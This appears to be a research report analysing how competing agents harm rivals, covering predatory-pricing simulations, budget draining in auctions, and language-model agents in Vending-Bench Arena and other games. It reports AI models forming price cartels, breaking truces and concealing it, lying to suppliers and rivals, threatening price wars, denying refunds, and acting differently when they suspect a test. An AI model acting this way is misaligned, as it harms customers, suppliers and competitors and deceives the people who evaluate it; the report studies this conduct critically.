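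The first sum is the sacrifice and the second is the recoupment. These match the terms of the inequality from economic theory, but without discounting or uncertainty about whether the rival will leave. If no rival leaves, the researchers set the measure to zero.

Suppose a firm's benchmark profits over four rounds are 5, 6, 8 and 11. It actually earns 2, 4, 12 and 16, and a rival leaves in round 3. Its sacrifice is 3 + 2 = 5 and its recoupment is 4 + 5 = 9, so its predatory incentive is +4. In this case the measure equals the firm's total actual profit minus its total benchmark profit, 34 − 30.

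The two can differ because each term leaves out rounds that have the opposite effect. If the firm had earned 14 and 6 in the last two rounds, its recoupment would be 6 and the measure would be +1, but its total profit would be 26, which is 4 less than the benchmark. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that the firm gained overall. The paper could have avoided this by also comparing total profits.

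The measure was strongly positive for firm 0 under dominance, and fell sharply but stayed positive under predation. It rose for firms 1 and 2 under marginalisation.

It was also positive for firms 1 and 2 under predation, because one of them survived and took over some of the other's customers. In the table, when firm 2 leaves, firm 1's demand rises from 0.88 to 1.00 and the most it can earn in a round rises about sixfold, while firm 0's maximum rises by only about 31%.

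Firm 1 played some part in the exit, since any price cut of 0.03 lowers each rival's next demand by 0.01. But its low price may have been an attempt to survive, and the measure would count the profit it gave up as a sacrifice whether or not it was. The measure can identify who gained from the exit but not who meant to cause it.

### How far the results depend on the rules

Firms in the study cannot sell at a loss. Its predators give up some profit but still cover their costs, so they would not meet the usual description of predatory pricing in Leslie (2023), *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, where the predator charges less than its cost.

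The price floor also affects which firms can be predators. Suppose firm 0 sells at its cost *c* every round and its rivals defend themselves by charging 0.8. Each rival then loses (0.8 − *c*)/3 of demand per round, or 0.8 − *c* over the three rounds before the last. Its demand starts at 1, so it falls below 0.8 only if *c* is less than 0.6. Firm 0, with a cost of 0.51, could therefore have driven out both rivals even if they had kept charging 0.8, though it would have earned nothing until the last round. With a cost above 0.6, firm 0 could drive out only a rival that charged more than the rival's own cost.

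A firm with the same cost as its rivals can't force any of them out. The finding that predation requires a cost advantage is therefore partly a result of the price floor. If firms could sell at a loss, the outcome might depend on which firm could afford to do so for longer. The model can't capture this because its firms have no cash balances and leave when they run out of customers.

Firms that exit in the paper's model can't return when prices rise, so the survivors can recoup their losses without the risk McGee described, that a closed refinery will reopen. Every result about recoupment depends on this assumption, which fits poorly with the paper's comparison of its exit rule to markets with low barriers to entry.

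Parekh (2025), in *The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets*, studied a market with a constant threat of entry, but used a language model rather than agents trained for the task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran the established firm for 300 periods in each of ten runs. It learned to prey when theory allowed either predation or accommodation, and was still aggressive when theory allowed only accommodation, but it had limited success at maximising profit. An agent can therefore behave like a predator even when rivals' exit is not permanent, though doing so may then be unprofitable.

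The rule that passes customers to the survivors has the largest effect on the results, because it also raises what customers are willing to pay. Suppose two identical firms each have a demand of 1 and a cost of 0.8. Each can earn at most 0.01 in a round. If one disappears, the other's demand rises to √2, or about 1.41, and it can earn 0.094. The survivor has twice as many customers but can make more than nine times the profit, so the rule makes recoupment unusually profitable.

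The same rule affects the welfare results. The study finds that exits often increased consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would pay and what they do pay, compared with the market where nobody can leave. Consumers' gains jumped at the cost level where predation began, and again where dominance began, but shrank as firm 0's advantage grew further and it could use its monopoly earlier. In the marginalisation regime, consumers gained from the price cuts that drove firm 0 out, and this gain also shrank as the cost gap widened. Total welfare, the sum of profits and consumer surplus, followed a similar pattern, so exits sometimes raised it.

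The paper attributes this to the low prices before the exit and the departure of inefficient firms. Both effects are plausible, but the demand rule can raise measured welfare without either. If the two identical firms from the earlier example both sell at cost, consumer surplus, as the study calculates it, is 2 × 0.2² = 0.080. If one firm vanishes and the other charges its most profitable price of 1.11, consumer surplus rises to 0.094. Consumers appear better off although the price is 38% higher, costs are the same and there was no price war.

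The researchers varied costs, algorithms and information but always kept this rule, so we can't tell from their results how much of the welfare gain comes from it. A fairer test would keep customers' willingness to pay the same after they move.

The game lasts only four rounds, so survivors have little time to charge high prices, which favours consumers. The researchers stopped there because each extra round makes it much harder to check for equilibrium. With 32 possible prices per round, there are about a million price sequences over four rounds and 34 million over five.

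The finding that learning agents will drive out a weaker rival when this is profitable seems fairly secure, because both algorithms reached the same regimes and the predators' strategies passed the check. How often driving out a rival would be profitable in a real market, and whether customers would benefit, depend much more on the rules above.

### Draining budgets in repeated auctions

Theorists have recently examined how far a bidder can exploit a rival that learns by a simple rule. The rule in Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, aims to spend a budget evenly. After each auction, the bidder changes its bid by

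η × (its budget per round − what it just paid),

where η is a small step size. Suppose bidders with 6 and 10 compete again, but now over 10,000 auctions, with the money scaled so that their combined budget is 1 per auction. The poorer bidder has 0.375 per auction and a step size of 0.01. If it pays 0.6 for an item, it lowers its next bid by 0.00225. If it pays nothing, it raises its bid by 0.00375.

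A rival that forces a bidder using this rule to overpay therefore makes it bid less for a while, which leaves it money for later auctions. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the bidder never runs out of money if its first bid is no higher than its budget per round. If it cares only about how many items it wins, its rivals can win at most 3√*T* more items in *T* auctions than their share of the total budget would give them. In the example, the poorer bidder's share is 3,750 items, and it is certain to get at least 3,450, even if its opponent knows the rule and bids only to exploit it.

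The guarantee is much weaker in a short series. Over 100 auctions, the same formula ensures only about 7 or 8 items out of a share of 37.5.

Some harm is still possible when items differ in value. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies two bidders with equal budgets and random values between 0 and 1 for each item. The winner pays the other's bid. The learner bids its value for each item times a factor, which it adjusts in the same way as above. If both bidders use the best such factor, each gets an average value of 0.33 per auction.

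An opponent that anticipates the learner's response can get 0.36. It bids high even on items it hardly wants, and wins a third of the items that are worth nothing to it. Its high bids make the learner pay more for each win, so the learner's factor settles at about 4.8 instead of 6, and the opponent pays less for the items it wants. By the paper's formulas, the learner's average value falls to 0.29, so the learner loses more than the opponent gains.

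The paper also proves that the opponent can't do much better than this in the long run, even by changing its strategy so that the learner never settles on one. The proof assumes that if the learner values an item at all, it values it at more than a tiny fraction of what the opponent would give for it. So simple budget pacing limits this kind of strategic harm but doesn't prevent it.

These proofs assume an opponent that already knows how its rival learns, so they don't show whether a learning agent would discover the strategy by itself. Recent experiments with learning bidders don't test this either. *DynamAuction* (2026), an environment for training agents in repeated auctions, leaves out budgets altogether. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) matches a learner against 20 bidders that pace their budgets over 12,000 auctions, and cuts those budgets from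 600 to 300 in one condition. Because the experimenters cut the budgets themselves, the comparison can't show whether the learner would try to deplete them.

*PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for automated advertising bidders, comes closer. It requires a good bidding program not to crowd out other advertisers, and it doubles the budgets of 7 of its 48 advertisers to test how the rest cope. It does not test whether the richer advertisers learn to exhaust the others' budgets. A direct test would train two agents on the auction with budgets of 10 and 6, with and without refills between sales.

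## Simulated businesses run by language models

The learning agents in *Algorithmic Predation* needed millions of practice games to discover that driving a rival out can be profitable. A language model is trained on text that covers price wars and cartels, so it can try both from the first round. It also writes out its reasoning, which researchers can read afterwards. The most detailed public record of such agents competing over a long period comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI models run businesses.

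### The vending machine game

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a single model, which gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds wholesalers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late, switch the goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model is told that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year.

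In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade stock and send money, and Andon scores each model on its own balance. TechFeed reported that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which model they were dealing with. Agents could report rivals to the management, which never intervened.

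The arena meets the four conditions for strategic harm. The agents compete every day for a year, and cash and stock carry over. An agent can affect what a rival sells and what it pays for goods, and a customer who finds one machine empty or expensive can use another. The scoring does not directly reward a rival's loss, unlike a tournament that ranks players against one another, so weakening a rival helps an agent only if the agent's own sales or margins improve.

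However, ruining a rival is hard. The location costs $2 a day, and the game ends early only for a model that fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row. A rival that stopped trading on the first day could pay the fee from its $500 for 250 days and would leave on day 261, giving the predator 104 days to recoup what it had sacrificed. McGee's point about rivals that close and wait applies here, since waiting costs very little.

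Running short of cash hurts an agent long before bankruptcy, because it can't restock without money. The fictional company that owns the machines gives no further help, so only a competitor could lend the agent money.

### Controlling a rival's supplies

Wholesale prices matter a great deal in this game. Andon found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half those its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted. An agent that knows a cheap supplier therefore has an advantage to protect, and an agent can raise its rivals' costs without changing its own prices by sending them to an expensive supplier.

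In a round that Andon reported in February 2026, Opus 4.6 competed against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to Inc., it misled its rivals into using expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret. Futurism adds that it sold stock at a markup to rivals that badly needed it, and that it later denied having misled them about suppliers.

Keeping a supplier secret is ordinary competition, since a business has no duty to share its contacts with rivals. But the false advice would have been pointless if it had no effect on the rivals' costs, so it fails the "but-for" test that Besanko and colleagues apply to price cuts. Its only downside for Opus 4.6 was the risk that a rival would find out and stop trusting it.

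Selling stock to a rival is harder to judge. Suppose an agent buys a drink for $1.00 and sells it to a rival for $1.60, when the rival's supplier charges $1.80. Both are better off that day. But the agent knows the rival's cost and can price its drinks just below $1.60 whenever it wants the rival's customers. It can also stop supplying the rival at a bad moment for it. The rival ends up worse off only if it relies on the arrangement and stops looking for a cheaper wholesaler.

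Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a plan of this kind from Claude Fable 5's private reasoning, which describes a chance to profit while "locking him [a competitor] into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon read this as a plan to dictate the competitor's prices. The harm would come in later rounds, as the definition of strategic harm requires, and the agent states its purpose. The quotation is evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show that the competitor became dependent.

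In the July round, TechFeed described wholesale discounts tied to retail prices. Such a discount lowers the buyer's costs and also discourages it from undercutting the seller, because the buyer loses the discount as soon as it does.

### Threats and broken truces

Most reported dealings between arena agents concern price agreements. Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors to propose charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a cartel that included all three competitors. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 accepted a similar offer, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly".

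A price agreement needs some way to deal with sellers that break it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 often threatened competitors with a price war if they stopped charging the agreed price. In one email it warned that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would run out of money first. It then asked the competitor to raise its prices again and promised to hold its own prices steady.

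Opus 4.8 used the long-purse argument to threaten its competitor. As this report uses the terms, the threat is punishment rather than predation, because Opus 4.8 wanted the competitor to stay in the market and charge more. The threat would have been weaker than it sounded if the competitor had realized that it could stop restocking and pay $2 a day.

In the July round, three models competed and made truces, and all three broke some. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the counts:

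- Claude Opus 5 broke eleven truces.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, broke two.
- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one.

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 hid one broken deal from Kimi K3 for a week. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar on a smaller scale, suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

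The counts of broken truces are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model made. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, so it had many chances to break one, while a model that rarely makes agreements has few. The counts also do not show why a model broke a truce. An agent that undercuts a truce takes customers the same day, and that gain alone could explain the eleven broken truces, without any plan to drain the other sellers' cash. Even a bankruptcy would not show intent, because sellers in Agent Bazaar, another simulated market, went bankrupt without anyone intending it.

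### Why the same agent colludes and preys

Opus 4.6 invited its competitors into a cartel while sending them to expensive suppliers, and Opus 5 kept proposing truces that it then broke. A small calculation shows how one aim, a larger bank balance, can lead to both patterns of behavior.

Suppose two machines together sell 20 drinks a day. Customers use the cheaper machine and split evenly if the prices match. Andon describes arena customers similarly, saying they almost always pick the cheapest options. The agent pays $1.00 per drink. If both machines charge $2.50, the agent sells 10 drinks and earns $15 a day.

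If the agreement collapses, the price falls until one seller can't match it without losing money. The agent can then charge a cent less than its rival's cost and sell all 20 drinks, so its profit depends on what the rival pays for stock.

| Rival's cost per drink | Agent's daily profit in the cartel | Agent's daily profit after the cartel collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | $15 | about $0 |
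| $1.40 | $15 | about $8 |
| $1.75 | $15 | about $15 |
| $1.90 | $15 | about $18 |

The agent needs the cartel when its rival buys as cheaply as it does, but it does better to take the whole market when the rival pays more than $1.75. Steering the rival towards expensive suppliers therefore helps the agent whether or not the cartel holds, because the rival is less tempted to cheat if it holds and the agent earns more if it collapses. The exclusion in the last row isn't predation in the strict sense, because the agent sacrifices no profit. It wins because its costs are lower, as firm 0 does in *Algorithmic Predation*.

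Similar arithmetic explains broken truces. An agent that agrees on $2.50 and quietly charges $2.40 sells all 20 drinks and earns $28 that day, $13 more than it would by keeping the agreement. If the rival's cost is $1.40 a drink and a price war follows, the agent earns $7 a day less than under the truce. The extra profit from one day of cheating therefore covers less than two days of war, while a week of unnoticed cheating brings in an extra $91, enough to cover 13 days.

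An agent gains by breaking truces when its rival is slow to notice and quick to forgive. Each new truce restores the high price that makes undercutting worthwhile. The fixed end date adds to the incentive, since rivals cannot respond to cheating on the last day. Pseudonyms also hide which model is which, so an agent's bad reputation cannot follow it into the next game.

While the rival charges $2.50 in good faith, it sells nothing. Losing its usual 10 sales a day for a week costs it $175 in revenue, more than a third of the $500 it started with. Early in the year, such a loss could leave its machine half empty for weeks, and the agent would gain from that too. Restoring the rival's lost revenue every night, like refilling a bidder's budget between auctions, would show whether the agent was only after the rival's sales or also wanted to leave it short of stock.

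Wiseman's firms chose between colluding and fighting according to their strength and patience. The arena's rules make rivals very hard to remove, so agreements to keep prices high should be more common there than fighting. Consistent with this, agents in an October 2026 study of pricing by language models tended to sustain high prices. The results might be quite different in an experiment where rivals could go bankrupt within weeks.

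A readiness to cooperate can also produce a cartel. In the moral-hazard experiments described earlier, a Fable model nearly always put the group's payoff above its own. In a vending market, an agent deals with the other sellers every day, while the customers who pay $2.50 are mostly strangers, so it may treat the sellers as its group. This is only a guess about why Fable 5 pursued price agreements so readily, and the two sets of experiments may have used different versions of the model. But it suggests that training an agent to get on well with others would not by itself protect the public from cartels.

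### Winning without harming rivals

Press reports of the July round overstated how profitable Opus 5's conduct was. Vending Times reported that Opus 5 finished the contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon's leaderboard lists that figure ($11,181.87 before rounding) as the average of five solo runs, in which Opus 5 had no rivals to collude with or deceive. In the arena, Opus 5 came second with an average of about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200, more than six times its starting money.

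Comparing solo and arena balances helps show how each model performed under competition. The September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Arena round | Solo average | Arena average | Arena as a share of solo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
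| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

Opus 5, the model with the most broken truces, lost the largest share of its solo income. Opus 5.5, which considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part in it, lost the smallest. The models faced different opponents in the two rounds, so the gap can't be attributed to collusion alone. Still, the result counts against the idea that an agent has to cheat its competitors to compete with them.

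None of the three models colluded in the September round, and together they finished with an average of $26,554 a game, about 50% more than the July trio. They were newer and better at the solo game, which probably explains most of the difference, but they evidently didn't need a cartel to make money.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games. That alone is weak evidence of a real advantage, because if all three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three games about a third of the time. Stronger evidence comes from the size of its lead, which averaged more than $2,400, and from its solo results, which were also far ahead.

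Andon caught the winner, GPT-6 Sol, lying to suppliers, keeping goods it had never been charged for and selling stock it had promised to pull. But this conduct harmed suppliers and customers, so it would have brought in just as much money with no rivals.

GPT-5.5 is a better example of a model that did well without misconduct. It beat Opus 4.7 in the arena in April 2026, and Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon also says GPT-5.5 scored well without misconduct, and found that the prices it quoted to suppliers were real. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, and it never accepted an invitation to collude in the June games.

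GPT-5.5 may still have profited from the cartels it stayed out of. If two sellers agree on $2.50 and a third charges $2.40, the third gets nearly all the customers, at a price kept high by its rivals' agreement. GPT-5.5's record of staying out of cartels therefore doesn't show how it would have done in a market where nobody colluded.

Refusing refunds was not necessary for winning either. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across its six arena games, according to TechRepublic, and still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Opus 5.5 turned down refund requests and Grok 4.7 turned down most of them, but both finished behind GPT-6 Sol. A vending machine refund costs a few dollars, while a good supplier can halve the cost of every item sold all year.

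Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than the models before it and earned much less in the solo game, but this doesn't show that better conduct reduces profits. Andon's explanation for the low earnings has little to do with ethics. Opus 4.8 wired about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the arena it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. When Andon reduced how much the model reasoned before acting, its results improved a good deal, though not to the level of Opus 4.7.

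### Differences between models and versions

Andon's posts cover about eight months, and conduct towards rivals changed sharply from one model to the next.

| Model | Round in 2026 | Reported conduct towards rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers, sold them stock at a markup |
| GPT-5.5 | April to June | Declined every invitation to collude in the June games |
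| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June | Joined cartels, threatened price wars to enforce them |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in its round, planned to make a rival dependent on its stock |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games, broke eleven truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a minimum price and undercut it, broke two truces |
| Kimi K3 | July | Broke one truce |
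| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | Did not collude |
| Grok 4.7 | September | Did not collude, but lied to rivals |

The table doesn't show a steady trend with capability. Among Anthropic's models, Andon saw less misconduct in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.6 or 4.7, then more in Fable 5. Cartels formed in every game with Opus 5 and in none with Opus 5.5 two months later. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol later became the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. These differences seem more likely to come from how each version was trained than from anything language models have in common.

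Agents that lie to suppliers don't always collude with rivals, either. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels but still invented quotes. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. That can be true of Anthropic's own tests even though Opus 5 broke eleven truces in Andon's market. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will treat competitors would need a test of that behavior.

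Most of the comparisons rest on very few games. Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon considered this too little evidence and ran 24 more simulations of other businesses, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The difference is probably real, but 24 runs are too few to establish it.

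Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as large. It therefore sent at least a dozen times as many emails about coordination. Some of its cartels may simply reflect how many messages it sent. Sending more messages is itself a trait of the model, but a limit on messages could change the ranking.

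The July result is similarly uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 by about $400 on average. Even in the solo game, where nobody interferes, the leaderboard lists Opus 5's five-run average with an uncertainty of ±$2,094. A few more arena games could easily have reversed the order.

Testing only three or four models together also makes it hard to tell how any one of them behaves in general, since each reacts to the others. In the June games, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but didn't send any, so it might have looked innocent among rivals like GPT-5.5. Soltes and Jung at Harvard tested 20 models, both alone and in markets of four agents. Their design allows a comparison of the same model with and without competitors, which is needed to separate a general habit of cutting corners from conduct aimed at rivals.

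### Reasoning logs as evidence of intent

Before it acts, a model of this kind writes out reasoning that the other agents can't see. Andon saves this text along with the emails, notes and payments, and draws on the reasoning for much of what it reports about motives. Researchers usually have less evidence of motives. Bidders in a laboratory auction leave only their bids, and a predatory firm's memos tend to become public only when someone sues.

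The logs' strongest evidence is of deception. Language models often misremember prices, so a false figure in an email may be a mistake. Andon therefore counts a false statement as a lie only when the true figure was in the text available to the model, or when the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The log of one run shows that Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, asked its supplier for $1.00 and was refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

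To show strategic harm, a log must contain evidence that the agent wanted to weaken a rival for the sake of later gains. Fable 5's remark about controlling the supply chain comes close. Opus 4.8's talk of deep reserves doesn't, because it appeared in an email meant to frighten a competitor, and a seller with no intention of fighting a price war has every reason to sound as if it would. Opus 4.8's statement in the same email that it didn't want a war is also unreliable evidence of its intentions, since it too was written to influence the competitor.

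A model's private reasoning can also be an unreliable guide to what it will do next, because it may contain reasons both for refusing and for going ahead. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered offering a rival a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed splitting products or setting minimum prices. The instruction to maximise the balance stayed the same in both cases.

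Quoted messages may also be unrepresentative. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a blog post quotes only the few that someone found most telling. Counts, such as the eleven truces or the thirty rejections, are more reliable if the counting rules are clear. The absence of any mention of harm in an agent's log proves little, because the agent may do lasting harm out of trained habit, like the firms in *Algorithmic Predation*, without any sign of it in its reasoning.

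In the logs, the models sometimes reasoned about the test itself. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip paying a customer's refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon found that Opus 4.8 was also often aware of being in a simulation, and that this affected its choices in both directions. Sometimes it reasoned that no real person would suffer. At other times it worried that the simulation might penalize it, and it turned down an offer to collude because that was "probably against the rules".

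This makes it hard to say whether the arena exaggerates misconduct or hides it. An agent that believes its customers are imaginary may do things it would not do to real ones, and Anthropic's guidance to Claude treats exploiting a mistake in a test environment as usually harmless. But an agent that suspects someone is grading its ethics may behave better than it would in an unwatched shop. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to make it. Andon speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much damage it would do.

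A model's reasons for behaving well also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse mostly because it feared the consequences. In an arena where management never punishes anyone, the two models might behave alike for a while, but only Opus 4.8 would have a reason to start colluding once it noticed the lack of punishment.

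Andon tells the models that only the final balance counts, and the rules don't mention competition law. Opus 4.8 checked for such a rule before it colluded. It noted that agents could report one another for unfair behaviour, but concluded that price coordination was a business strategy because nothing listed it as forbidden. A company that deployed the same model in a real shop could add a sentence prohibiting price coordination. Anthropic's guidance asks Claude to comply when explicitly told not to exploit a loophole, so running a round of the arena with that sentence added would show how much of the conduct comes from the model and how much from its instructions.

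## Auctions, negotiations and shared resources: experiments with language models

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena can hurt one another in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether anyone intended a rival's loss. Other researchers have put language models into smaller games with limited money, scarce goods and a record of every bid. Draining a rival's budget should be easier to spot in these games because auction theory describes how it works. A bidder pushes up the price a rival pays, then profits at a later sale.

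### Bidding for computer time

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents share one computer. Each agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and has to run the program to find out what it does. Only one agent can use the computer at a time, so they bid for turns of up to 300 seconds. In the basic set-up, an agent starts each task with 1,000 credits and 25 minutes. In every round of bidding, it announces the place in the queue it wants, the time it needs and its bid. The agents can then message one another privately before they vote on the order. The prompts tell them to rank mainly by price, but nothing forces them to.

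Credits carry over between rounds of a task, so a worker that overspends early has less to spend later. The experimenters refill every budget before the next task, and only the workers' memories and reports carry over. A worker could therefore benefit from a rival's lack of credits only until the task ends.

The payment rule also makes it expensive to drain a rival's budget. In the two-item auction, the losing bidder paid nothing, so A could push up B's price for free. Here every worker that gets a place in the queue pays its own bid, even in last place. If A bids 400 and this makes B bid 450 instead of 300, B spends an extra 150, but A spends 400 on second place. A would share the benefit of B's smaller balance with three other workers. A also can't tell how close B is to running out, because the prompts tell workers to keep their balances secret.

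Kumar and colleagues describe no worker that bid in order to drain another's credits. This is weak evidence that none did, because they had language models sort the negotiations into 21 types of behaviour, none of which covers draining. In the closest example they quote, a worker decides which rival to target with its messages, but it wanted that rival's vote rather than its credits.

In some runs, one worker started with 500 credits more than the others. Kumar and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. With one rich worker, both models' average bids rose between the first task and the last, Luna's more sharply. With equal budgets, GLM-5.3's bids fell. The researchers suggest that the rich worker made the others more aggressive. If so, it caused them to spend more of their credits, whether or not it intended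 to, because they paid what they bid.

The unequal budgets probably contributed to the rising bids, because GLM-5.3 workers with equal budgets got the same reports after each task and bid less. The reports may also have raised bids. Each report includes an instruction to drop whatever strategy failed to finish the task, and no model finished any program in the first task, so a worker that had bid modestly might bid more next time.

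Having more credits helped the two models' rich workers in different ways. A win in this table means first place in the queue.

| Rich worker's remaining budget | GLM-5.3: wins | GLM-5.3: average bid | Luna: wins | Luna: average bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 66% | 45% of 78 rounds | 472 | 84% of 44 rounds | 1,136 |
| 33% to 66% | 25% of 28 rounds | 239 | 33% of 3 rounds | 300 |
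| Less than 33% | 11% of 28 rounds | 81 | 53% of 17 rounds | 176 |

GLM-5.3's rich worker spent heavily at first and then fell behind, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as poor budgeting. The worker still won 34% of its rounds overall, more than the 20% equal share, so the extra credits gave it some advantage.

The paper calls Luna's advantage durable and says that its rich worker rarely ran low, but the paper's own counts fit this poorly. Luna's rich worker had less than a third of its budget left in 17 of 64 rounds, a larger share than GLM-5.3's 28 of 134. The bid sizes suggest a simpler explanation. Luna's average bid at full budget was 1,136, more than any rival's entire budget of 1,000, so rivals could rarely match it. One such bid leaves 364 of the original 1,500, which would explain why the worker spent only three rounds in the middle range.

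The rich worker probably kept winning because its rivals were nearly out of money too. In a separate set of Luna runs, the median winning bid was 750 early on and 1,000 by the end. A rival that had paid 750 would have 250 left, less than the rich worker's 364. On this reading, the workers exhausted their own budgets, and the richest benefited without planning to.

Wealth may also have mattered less among GLM-5.3 workers because they formed alliances. Votes settle the queue, so a group can outvote a rich bidder. GLM-5.3 workers traded favours only when they could remember earlier rounds, and then in 18% of rounds. Luna workers never traded favours.

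In 2% of rounds with Claude Opus 5, 3% with Kimi K3 and 6% with GLM-5.2, allied workers put a partner ahead of an outsider with a similar claim. The outsider lost time it needed, because waiting in the queue counts against a worker's 25 minutes. But the allies gained an earlier turn, which would have been reason enough to do this even if the outsider had lost nothing.

Workers also passed up easy chances to harm one another. In one round, a GLM-5.2 worker with the highest bid, 300, gave up first place to a rival that needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare. Keeping first place could have put that rival out of action until the next task. When GLM-5.3 workers had too little time left to use a turn, some bid nothing, though they could have spent their expiring credits on holding up the queue. The prompts discourage pointless bids, so bidding nothing may reflect obedience more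 than goodwill.

### Who overspends in a card game

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a German card game from 1985 in which four players collect sets of four animal cards. A player's score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. Each player starts with 90 coins and receives 850 more in four payments, and unspent money carries over for the whole game. A player without money stays in the game.

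On its turn, a player either auctions a new card to the others or challenges a rival for an animal they both hold. The challenger offers a face-down pile of money cards, some of which may be worth nothing. The rival can take the pile unseen and give up its animals, or make a counteroffer with a pile of its own. If it makes a counteroffer, they swap piles, and whoever offered more wins the animals.

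The researchers ran 242 games with seven cheap language models and three simple programs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, winning 72.9% of the games used for the ranking. One of the programs, which tracks what its rivals hold, came second, ahead of the other six models.

The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also spent its money least effectively. Its average bid was 2.5 times the value of the complete set, and it overbid almost as heavily early in the game as late. It earned 0.23 points for each coin it spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. It bid more money than it had in 1.2% of auctions, the highest rate of any player, and in one game it started a challenge with no money. Early bids by Gemini 3 Flash averaged about a quarter of a set's value, and it spent heavily only near the end.

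Players could ruin themselves without a rival's involvement, so a player running out of money in this game is poor evidence that a rival caused it. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding, which is almost all the money the game's bank gives a player. The rules partly explain this habit, since an auction ends only when everyone passes in the same round, and the simple programs often raised their own bids too.

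Müller and Müller measure each player's own bids and spending, not whether strong models make rivals overpay. Under the rules, a player has limited reason to make a rival overpay in someone else's auction, because the extra coins go to the auctioneer, who is another player.

A has a better opportunity to drain B's money when B is the auctioneer, because an auctioneer can keep a card by paying the highest bidder the amount of its bid. Suppose B needs one more card to complete a set, and A bids 300 for it. If B keeps the card, it pays A 300. If B lets the card go, A has spent 300 on a card it has no use for, which is the usual risk of pushing up a price.

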